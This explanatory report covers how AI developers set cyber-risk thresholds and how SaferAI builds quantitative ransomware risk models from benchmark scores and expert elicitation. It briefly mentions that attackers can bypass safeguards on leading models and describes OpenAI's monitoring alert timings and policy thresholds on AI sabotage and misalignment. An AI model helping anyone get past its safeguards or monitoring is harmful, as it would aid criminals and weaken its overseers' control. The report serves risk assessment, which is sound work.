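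The ranking also depends on the method. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI counted only commitments in the policies themselves, while other assessors also considered published safety research and reports on individual models. It also checked whether a policy had thresholds but not whether they were set at the right level, so a company could score well with a threshold that was far too high. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which company is safest. The finding that the policies lack numbers is more reliable, since anyone can check it by reading them.

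### The current wording of developers' thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new policies since the review, but neither company has attached a maximum probability to its thresholds.

Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on 2 December. The policy has four capability thresholds, none specifically for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research. The stricter of the two weapons standards applies to models that could replace scarce world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon. Anthropic roughly describes the severity it has in mind as an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The matching safeguard standard is a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm.

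The threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. These are measurable KRIs, but no risk model links them to a probability of harm.

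Anthropic's control targets are mostly comparisons. For example, it plans to keep its filters at least as robust as the first version, and to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. An outsider could check whether the company had met such a target without learning how many attackers would still get through.

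Anthropic has dropped its broader promise to pause, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This is much narrower than the SaferAI halting rule, which applies whatever competitors do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving his personal views, Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

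OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a halting rule. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rule doesn't define that standard by how much risk remains.

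In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. In August, it had already reported a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met OpenAI's new security requirements.

OpenAI also published figures that resemble KCIs. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These figures measure how quickly the company responds, but a risk model would also need the share of dangerous actions that the monitoring system misses.

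In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document sorts capabilities into tiers, and its top two cyber tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical. OpenAI reports that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but its rules for accepting risk don't set a maximum probability. They do include a safety margin of sorts, because OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

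The Google DeepMind framework that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 came closer to pairing KRIs with KCIs. It matched its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with RAND security levels and explained the matches. For example, it recommended much stronger security for models that could greatly speed up AI research, because a thief could use them to build even more powerful systems. But it tied the thresholds only to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Google DeepMind described its thresholds as exploratory and declined to set any criteria for acceptable risk.

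## How does a risk model connect a test score to harm?

In the previous section's invented example, an AI model's score of 60% corresponded to a 4% chance per year of a catastrophic cyberattack. To produce such a figure for a real AI model, researchers need a risk model with realistic numbers. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method for building one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They applied it to cyberattacks in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

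The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of risk scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world without useful AI help.
4. Choose the test scores that will serve as key risk indicators.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for yearly harm.

### Choosing the scenarios

The researchers describe each attack by its actor, target and method. They classify actors on a RAND scale of cyber operations, which runs from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority work of the most capable states (OC5). Existing lists of actors, targets and methods give about 560 combinations. The researchers removed those that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference, which left nine.

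| Attackers | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs (OC1) | Small and mid-sized businesses | Deceptive emails and altered invoices |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small and mid-sized businesses | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| A gang of about ten professionals (OC3) | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding services with traffic |
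| A gang of about ten professionals (OC3) | Smaller businesses | Ransomware |
| A gang of about ten professionals (OC3) | Large businesses | Ransomware |
| A leading cyber institution (OC4) | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| A leading cyber institution (OC4) | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage |
| A top state unit (OC5) | Weapons and aerospace manufacturer | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. Comparing the scenarios within each pair could show whether AI helps attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

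This selection favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues defend it by arguing that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, but that argument weakens the longer the models stay in use. The nine scenarios are also too narrow to add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. The researchers measure all harm in dollars of economic damage, so deaths in a blackout would not count.

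### The four factors

For each scenario, the researchers multiply the same four factors as in the earlier example of countries A and B:

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Separating actors from attempts is useful because AI could affect them differently. It might let new gangs enter the business or let existing gangs work faster.

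When the factors are uncertain, multiplying their averages gives the right average harm only if the factors vary independently. Murray and colleagues mostly assume they do, apart from the shared influence of the AI's capability. They acknowledge that a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers, which the model leaves out. This omission would make the estimate too low, although the new attackers might also be less skilled than existing gangs and lower the average success rate.

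A simpler approach is to ask experts to estimate the total harm directly. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guesses that this would work better than modelling. Halstead and Righetti took a similar approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of self-spreading malware. They asked experts to estimate yearly damage if a particular AI capability became widely available, and the median estimate rose two- to fivefold.

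Errors in a chain of estimates multiply. If an attack has nine steps and experts overestimate the chance of each by a tenth, their estimate of the overall chance of success will be more than twice what it should be. Detail makes a model easier to challenge and correct, but it doesn't make the first version more accurate.

### Splitting an attack into steps

The chance of success is the most complicated factor, so the researchers divide it further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 categories, such as "initial access" and "exfiltration". A more detailed model could map every route through a particular company's network, but it would need far more estimates and would not represent other companies well.

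A category becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. The researchers then multiply the chances of the steps:

chance of success = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × … × P(last step | previous step, B)

B is the AI's level on the relevant benchmark, and the vertical bar means "given". P(step 2 | step 1, B) is the chance that attackers who have completed the first step with the help of an AI at level B also complete the second.

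The conditions matter because success at one step is evidence of skill. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest complete each step only 10% of the time. On average, gangs complete the first step 50% of the time. Most gangs that do so are skilled, so their chance of completing the second step is 82%, and the chance of completing both is 50% × 82%, or 41%. Multiplying the two 50% averages gives only 25%, so an estimator who forgets the condition will make long attacks look much harder than they are.

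The formula also assumes that every step is necessary and that each one either succeeds or fails. This tends to make the estimate too low, because a partly successful attack can still do harm. A gang that encrypts a company's files but fails to steal copies may still receive a ransom, though in the model its attack has failed and done no damage.

Some steps have several parts, and the researchers can combine these in three ways. The percentages below are invented and assume two parts, one with a 40% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance.

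| Type | When the step succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both parts succeed | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| OR | Either part succeeds, and the attacker can try both | 40% + 50% − 20% = 70% |
| CHOICE | The attacker can try only one part, and it succeeds | 45%, if attackers choose each equally often |

The OR calculation treats the two routes as independent. A company with good security staff would probably block both, so 70% may be too high. On the other hand, the researchers give no weight to routes they haven't listed, which could make the figure too low. Modellers normally add a term for these.

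Splitting a step makes each question easier to answer, but it also increases the number of routes the modellers could miss. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, so their combined answers might describe an attack nobody could carry out. The researchers therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step as a whole.

### The ransomware baseline

In the published example, an OC3 gang attacks a smaller business with ransomware rented from a larger criminal group. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

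The researchers estimate the number of gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They assume that about 200 are OC3 gangs, that 40% of those gangs attack businesses of the right size, and that 40% of the gangs attacking such businesses both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, and applying that share leaves roughly 10 gangs. Several of these shares are guesses, and the researchers give a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

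The researchers estimate the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways. The gang's working time would allow about 150. Figures for past successes, combined with an assumed 10% success rate, imply 350. A gang that needed one paid ransom a month to keep going would have to make about 400. The researchers choose 200, giving most weight to working time.

The figure of 350 attempts a year may be far too high. It is based on each of a gang's ten members carrying out three or four successful attacks a year. Data on convicted individuals partly support this. But other data behind the figure are for attacks per affiliate, and the researchers elsewhere define an affiliate as a whole gang. If the whole gang succeeds three or four times a year, it makes only about 35 attempts.

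Eleven of the 14 MITRE categories appear in the ransomware model. Two cover preparation, and the researchers set them at 100% because a gang that fails to prepare never makes an attempt. The other nine have these baseline values:

| Step | What the gang must do | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Enter the network | 60% |
| Execution | Run its own programs | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
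| Discovery | Find important systems and files | 85% |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | 65% |
| Collection | Gather valuable data | 90% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its programs | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 85% |
| Impact | Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |

None of the steps looks especially difficult, but together they give a success rate of only 6.4%.

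For the damage, the researchers estimate that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which works out to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, costs another $650,000. The baseline is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million per year

The researchers round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million. As a check, they scale up the gangs' ransom income to all of the roughly 3,000 people they believe work as affiliates. The result is about $600 million a year, fairly close to the estimated $813 million in ransoms paid worldwide in 2024. The check is weak because the 3,000 is an assumption and ransom income doesn't include recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage.

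A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviews catch mistakes, the researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons for them, and gave the scenario to one expert. He disagreed with all three changes, but he knew that some values might be false, and he found a privilege escalation estimate of 90% only "a little high" when the original was 70%.

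The baseline may also include some AI help. It is meant to describe attackers whose AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the risk model, but much of the data comes from the previous two or three years, and by May 2024 GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of Cybench. If criminals were already benefiting from such AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

Cybercrime has a historical record, but when Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a quantitative minimum.

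### Choosing the indicators

Murray and colleagues considered several types of key risk indicator and chose benchmarks because testers can run them cheaply on every new model. Red-teaming and controlled studies of people working with AI can give fuller evidence, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date as new models appear. Reports of real AI-assisted attacks are still too scarce to use.

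They examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for ones that met five criteria:

- The best AI models still score well below the maximum.
- The research community uses and trusts the benchmark.
- The tasks are realistic and relevant to the attack.
- The scoring method is fixed, so no AI model acts as judge.
- Researchers can rank the tasks by difficulty.

Most of the benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions or AI judges. The researchers kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. A benchmark can quickly stop meeting the first criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved about 60%.

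The researchers then matched each factor to one of the two benchmarks. Some matches are sensible, such as using BountyBench for initial access, because it includes breaking into public-facing software. Others are weak. For the chance that a victim pays, they use Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang can encrypt files. They concede that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations, and that the size of the ransom may have little to do with either score.

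The researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access or money). This gap matters most in the phishing scenario, where estimators have to guess how persuasive an AI is from how well it hacks.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes the use of only two benchmarks as probably the main limitation of its approach. Some of the experts had complained that a task was irrelevant to the step they were estimating. The researchers plan to add evidence from simulated networks, records of what AI models do during tests, and real incidents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that no single benchmark is enough to determine whether a model has crossed an intolerable risk threshold.

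### From a score to a risk factor

No dataset shows how a gang's success rate changes with an AI's Cybench score, so the researchers rely on judgment. They give estimators a benchmark task, tell them to assume it is the hardest one an AI can solve consistently, and ask what the value of the risk factor would be if attackers had that AI. Repeating this for five or ten tasks of increasing difficulty produces a table of values, and modellers can interpolate between them.

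To use the table for a real AI model, the researchers must first turn its score into a level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 Cybench tasks, and they treated these as the 20 easiest of the 42 in the benchmark's online collection. The hardest of those with estimates was the 19th, so they used its values. An AI that solved a different 20 tasks would get the same values, even if its strengths were more useful to criminals.

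The researchers make two further assumptions, both of which raise the estimate. First, they assume that every attacker in the scenario has full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, as if it had no safeguards, because people can still bypass the safeguards on leading models. Second, they assume that defenders don't respond. Companies could use AI to find and fix their own flaws, but the researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster.

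### Combining the estimates

The researchers represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables with arrows leading to it. The benchmark level is the root, with no arrows leading to it. Arrows run from it to the number of actors, the attempts, the attack steps and the damage, and from those to yearly harm. A user who knows an AI's level can fix the root at that value, and one who is unsure can spread the probability over several levels.

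Bayesian networks can also use other kinds of evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises a workshop, describes a separate approach that uses these networks to set risk thresholds. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, red-teaming and other evaluations can inform the variables alongside benchmarks.

Estimators give a range as well as a best guess, and the researchers fit a distribution to each answer. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to either side. For quantities such as the number of gangs they use a PERT distribution, a version of the beta stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*. If *m* is the most likely value, its mean is:

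mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

With a minimum of 1 gang, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 50, the mean is about 15. The long upper tail raises the mean above the most likely value.

A computer then combines the distributions through Monte Carlo sampling. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible yearly harm.

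Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the connections between that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% success rate, another expects 30 gangs with a 15% success rate, and each gang attacks once a year. The first expects 0.5 successful attacks a year and the second expects 4.5, for an average of 2.5. If the computer mixed their answers, it would sometimes pair 10 gangs with 15%, or 30 gangs with 5%. The average would fall to 2, and the totals of 0.5 and 4.5 would come up less often.

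### The ransomware model at a higher score

The published estimates include the case of an AI that can solve the hardest task the researchers selected from each benchmark. On Cybench, that task ranks 38th of 42 in difficulty. The values below come from language models that the researchers prompted to answer as security experts.

| Factor | Benchmark | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | BountyBench | 10 | 17.7 |
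| Attempts per gang per year | BountyBench | 200 | 250 |
| Initial access | BountyBench | 60% | 77% |
| Execution | BountyBench | 50% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | 70% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | 65% | 71% |
| Impact | Cybench | 80% | 84% |
| Other four steps combined | None | 59% | 59% |
| **Chance of success** | | **6.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Chance that the victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 29.8% |
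| Average ransom when paid | Cybench | $550,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $761,000 |
| **Damage per success** | | **$815,000** | **$947,000** |
| **Yearly harm** | | **$104 million** | **$555 million** |

Yearly harm rises more than fivefold because four factors increase together: the number of gangs by 77%, attempts by 25%, the success rate by 107% and damage by 16%. A benchmark that tracked only one of these factors would miss most of the increase.

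The success rates of four steps stay the same because the researchers didn't estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This saves work, but failures at these four steps together stop 41% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If AI made all four steps certain to succeed, yearly harm would rise by another 70%.

The $555 million comes from multiplying the most likely values together. In the researchers' simulation, the most common total is much lower, at $196 million, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The figure is lower partly because the estimates for several steps have long tails on the low side, which multiplying the most likely values ignores. For initial access, for example, the most likely value is 77%, but the range is 25% to 92%. With these tails included, the success rate in the simulation peaks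 at only about 4%.

The range describes uncertainty about *average* yearly harm and leaves out variation from year to year. A 95th percentile of $2.9 billion therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance of losing more than that next year. A company could compare the results with a cap on expected harm, but not with a cap on the chance of a large loss. The estimate of expected harm may also be too low, because experts thinking about an average can easily overlook rare disasters. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those separately.

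To account for safeguards, the researchers suggest multiplying harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. The multiplier should apply only to the added harm, which is $451 million in the example, because gangs without AI would still do $104 million of damage. A company that allowed $100 million of added harm from this scenario would have to keep about 78% of gangs from getting useful help.

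As in the previous section's example, an error in the risk estimate leads to safeguards that are too weak or too strong. If average harm with AI were $196 million and the baseline stayed the same, the company would need no safeguards. If average harm were $2.9 billion, the safeguards would have to stop more than 96% of gangs.

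## How do experts turn a score into a probability?

The risk model in the previous section depends on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how often an attack step would succeed if the attackers had an AI model with a given test score. SaferAI has twice asked cybersecurity experts to estimate these numbers. A pilot published in March 2025 covered one step of one attack, and a larger study later that year covered the whole ransomware scenario. Both studies followed the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method.

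### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the evidence and answers alone. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

Under IDEA, experts discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make each other question their first answers. They don't have to agree, whereas some Delphi studies continue until the answers converge.

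In its full form, the protocol asks an expert four things about each quantity:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Many surveys set the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. People tend to give ranges too narrow for the confidence they claim. Letting experts choose a range and then rate their confidence in it is meant to reduce this bias.

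Suppose two experts both put the chance of breaking into a network at 70%, with a range of 50% to 85%. One is 90% confident in the range and the other only 60%. Modellers would fit a wider distribution to the second expert's answers, because that expert sees a 40% chance that the truth lies outside the range. If a survey recorded only the ranges, the two experts would look equally certain.

### The March 2025 pilot

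*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts considered a gang that uses targeted deceptive emails to get into the systems of an S&P 500 company. The experts estimated the chance that the gang would then create and deploy working malware, assuming that the emails had already worked and that the gang had full access to the AI's capabilities. The researchers gave them a baseline of 25% without AI, taken from professional forecasters in another study.

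Each expert saw five Cybench tasks, from the easiest to the hardest. The researchers ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them. For each task, the expert estimated the gang's chance of success if that task was the hardest the AI could solve.

The online workshop lasted two hours, with only 15 minutes for each task. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise.

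Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine attended. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers dropped the answers of two others who had misread the question. This is apparently why the published answers come from seven people on the first two tasks and five on the rest. The experts worked in two separate groups. Group A shrank from four members to three, and group B from three to two.

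| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden data in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Exploiting a memory flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Getting around a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escaping from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
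| Getting past a web application firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later calculated in *Scalable Delphi* that the two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The gap was about one point on the easiest task and 34 points on the hardest.

On the hardest task, the members of group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of group B answered 38%. The average of all five answers is 58%, which is not close to any expert's answer. If the other factors in the risk model stayed the same, group A's average would nearly triple estimated yearly harm, while group B's would raise it by about half.

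### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve the harder tasks would help them a lot. Group B saw competition tasks as isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals know how to get the most out of an AI model.

The groups had the same evidence but disagreed about its relevance to real crime, so a more precise Cybench score wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more competition tasks won't help. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI.

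Discussion may have increased disagreement on some tasks. On the fourth task, group A's average rose from 52% to 58% after its members talked, while group B's stayed at about 33%. On the last task, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to whether it resembled a real network.

With only one group, the researchers would have reported either 72% or 38%, and the members would have seemed to agree closely either way. Agreement within a small panel is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right. But discussion did seem to help with misunderstandings. For example, one member of group B started at 75% on the easiest task and came down to 30%.

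Another weakness of the design was that the tasks came in order of difficulty, so some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an easy but tedious task can take hours. The fastest team took about three times as long to beat the Python filter as to exploit the memory flaw, yet group A thought an AI that could beat the filter would be slightly less useful to the gang.

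The experts also wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how much time the gang had, and whether the AI could solve a task reliably or just once. SaferAI later clarified the last point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, and failing most of the time on anything harder.

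### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the larger study, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. Experts who already believed that AI matters for hacking may have been more willing to join, which would push the estimates up.

The experts estimated ten risk factors in the ransomware scenario at five levels of AI capability, so each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. They did this in their own time, then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Afterwards the experts could revise all 50 answers.

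They also had much more help than the experts in the pilot. SaferAI's method includes giving them historical figures, incident reports, forecasting advice and short exercises in judging their own confidence.

SaferAI estimates that this one scenario cost about $10,000 and took about eight weeks. At that rate, all nine scenarios would cost $90,000 and take 72 weeks if the researchers did them one after another. AI models would improve a lot in that time. SaferAI therefore tried using language models in place of the experts.

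### Counts and probabilities

The experts disagreed much more about counts and dollar amounts than about probabilities. Their estimates of the number of gangs, for example, spread further apart as the AI became more capable, while the spread of their probability estimates stayed about the same.

This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The gang already has a 60% chance of getting into the network without AI, so AI can add at most 40 percentage points. The number of gangs has no such limit and could grow from 10 to 20 or 500. Experts can also learn little from a hacking task about how many people would take up ransomware if it became easier.

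Lorenz and Fritz report the experts' answers for the two counts:

| | Without AI | AI solves the easiest selected task (first-round mean) | AI solves the hardest selected task (first-round mean) | AI solves the hardest selected task (final median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 22 | 52 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 354 | 524 | 400 |

The final medians imply three times as many gangs, each making twice as many attempts, which means six times as many attacks even if none is more likely to succeed. The first-round means imply almost 14 times as many. Some of the difference comes from experts changing their answers between rounds, and some may come from a few very high estimates, which raise a mean much more than a median.

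A few answers suggest that the experts found the exercise difficult. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much worse off. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability. That expert may have believed that better AI makes no further difference, or may have been tired.

One question was ambiguous. Experts had to estimate the average ransom across successful attacks, using a worksheet that listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. They could start from $550,000 or, by counting the victims who pay nothing, from $165,000. The human panel started from $550,000, which was the correct reading because the risk model applies the 30% separately. Starting from $165,000 would have counted non-payment twice and cut the estimated ransom income by 70%.

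The written reasons are less informative than one might hope. The experts left about 13% of the boxes blank. Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to classify the rest. It labeled 66% as expressing real uncertainty and only 17% as discussing whether the benchmark task was relevant, even though participants in the pilot had disagreed about its relevance.

### What "coherence to consensus" measures

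The researchers had no correct answers to compare the estimates with, so they tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they compared the width of each range with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's mean.

They then calculated a Spearman correlation for each expert, which measures how closely two rankings match. An expert scores 1 if their ranges always get wider as their answers get further from the group's, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The scores, which the researchers call "coherence to consensus", ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

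The test is based on the idea that someone who disagrees with eight equally well-informed colleagues should have some doubts. A low score could therefore mean that an expert is overconfident when no one else shares their view, or too hesitant when everyone agrees.

The score doesn't measure accuracy, because the group may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of success is 30% and the group's mean is 60%. An expert who answers 60% with a narrow range looks coherent but is badly wrong, and still scores higher than one who correctly answers 30% with a narrow range, perhaps after years of investigating such attacks.

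The pilot shows how arbitrary the consensus can be. On its hardest task, an expert who answered 40% would have been two percentage points from group B's average and 32 from group A's, and so could have looked sensible in group B but overconfident in group A.

To measure the experts' accuracy, researchers would need to ask them some questions with known answers. Some elicitation methods use the results to give more accurate experts more weight, but SaferAI's simulation weights all experts equally.

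### Should experts estimate the damage directly?

Fabien Roger, the commenter in the previous section who preferred direct estimates, co-authored the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. He suggested describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them directly for the median yearly damage. Jakub Kryś, a SaferAI researcher who worked on the cyberattack models, defended the more detailed approach over direct estimates.

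Roger's main concern is that multiplying separate factors may miss feedback. If AI makes attacks more profitable, criminals may launch many more of them. As losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will run out. Experts who estimate total damage can account for these effects, at least roughly.

In an invented example, AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. If nothing else changes, harm doubles. If the higher profits also attract 50% more gangs, harm triples. If companies then stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded, harm is 50% above its original level.

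SaferAI's method can capture some of this. The same experts estimate both the success rate and the number of gangs, and the researchers ask them to consider whether AI would attract new attackers. An expert who expects attacks to succeed more often can therefore give a higher number of gangs. Roger's objection is strongest on better defences, which the experts have no similar way to include because the model assumes that defenders don't respond.

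He also thinks direct estimates would make better use of what people know about a particular AI model. For example, he thinks people can learn little from benchmark scores about the likely impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He would still want experts to explain their reasoning, with rough calculations if useful, so that others could check it.

Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. An expert asked to estimate total damage has to imagine the attackers, the victims and the defences, so two experts may give different answers because they have different scenarios in mind. A detailed model also shows which steps contribute most to the harm, which helps defenders decide where to spend money.

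He agreed that the lack of feedback was probably the biggest drawback of the current models. Modellers could add statistical links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. The number of possible links also grows quickly as factors are added. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

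Kryś also argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total probably disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and that disagreement doesn't show in the finished model. Kryś answered that the experts might have been imagining different scenarios when they estimated the total.

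The two SaferAI studies give some support to both Kryś and Roger. The pilot asked about a single attack step, and the groups still ended up 34 points apart on the hardest task, so a narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement. But it did make it easy to find why the groups disagreed, as Kryś would expect. In the larger study, the experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of gangs, which depend on the whole economics of cybercrime. Breaking the problem into parts still left some questions almost as broad as the one Roger wants to ask.

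### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

To support the detailed approach, Kryś cited a textbook that points to three studies published between 1988 and 1996. He noted that the studies were old and might not apply to AI risk.

One of the three, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), does support him. It found that estimates built from conditional probabilities, such as the chance of an event if some other event happens, were more accurate and more consistent than direct estimates. It attributes this to combining several answers, which reduces random errors and makes extreme estimates less common. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* models random error mathematically, and in its model the benefit of building estimates this way depends on the characteristics of the component estimates.

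Random errors are the easier kind to reduce. In the previous section's example, overestimating each of nine attack steps by a tenth more than doubled the estimated chance of success. If errors of that size were independent, some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the combined estimate would typically be off by only about a third.

The pilot suggests that an expert's errors are often in the same direction. Someone who overrates the importance of hacking competitions will probably overestimate AI's effect on most steps of an attack. Averaging or multiplying that person's answers won't remove the error or account for a factor that the modellers left out, such as better defences.

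Other research gives less support for splitting questions. In one experiment on forecasting real events, 36 people did about as well on compound events as on simple ones, which weakens the case for breaking compound events down. A forum review, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, finds only weak evidence that multiplying component probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. A reader of the review objected that whether splitting helps depends on the question. It clearly helps with some problems, such as estimating the mass of the Earth, where people know more about the parts than the total.

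Cybercrime only partly fits that description, because security companies have data on how often attackers get into networks, but nobody has comparable data on how AI changes the number of gangs. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, participants doubted that current data justified more complex models, and the organisers warned that extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy.

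### What a fair comparison would need

SaferAI hasn't compared the two methods. Kryś would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones, but SaferAI has been short of time and of money to pay experts.

A fair comparison would have to give both sets of experts the same information about the AI model and ask them about the same scenario over the same year. It should also have two versions, one with fixed defences and one in which defenders can respond. If only the direct estimates allowed for better defences, the results would differ even if both methods worked equally well. But holding defences fixed throughout would remove the main advantage Roger claims for his approach.

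The researchers would need several panels for each method and should assign experts to them at random. The pilot's two groups used the same method and still disagreed widely, so researchers who compared only one panel per method could easily mistake a difference between people for a difference between methods. Recruitment would be difficult, because at the larger study's acceptance rate they would have to approach about 170 experts to fill four panels of nine.

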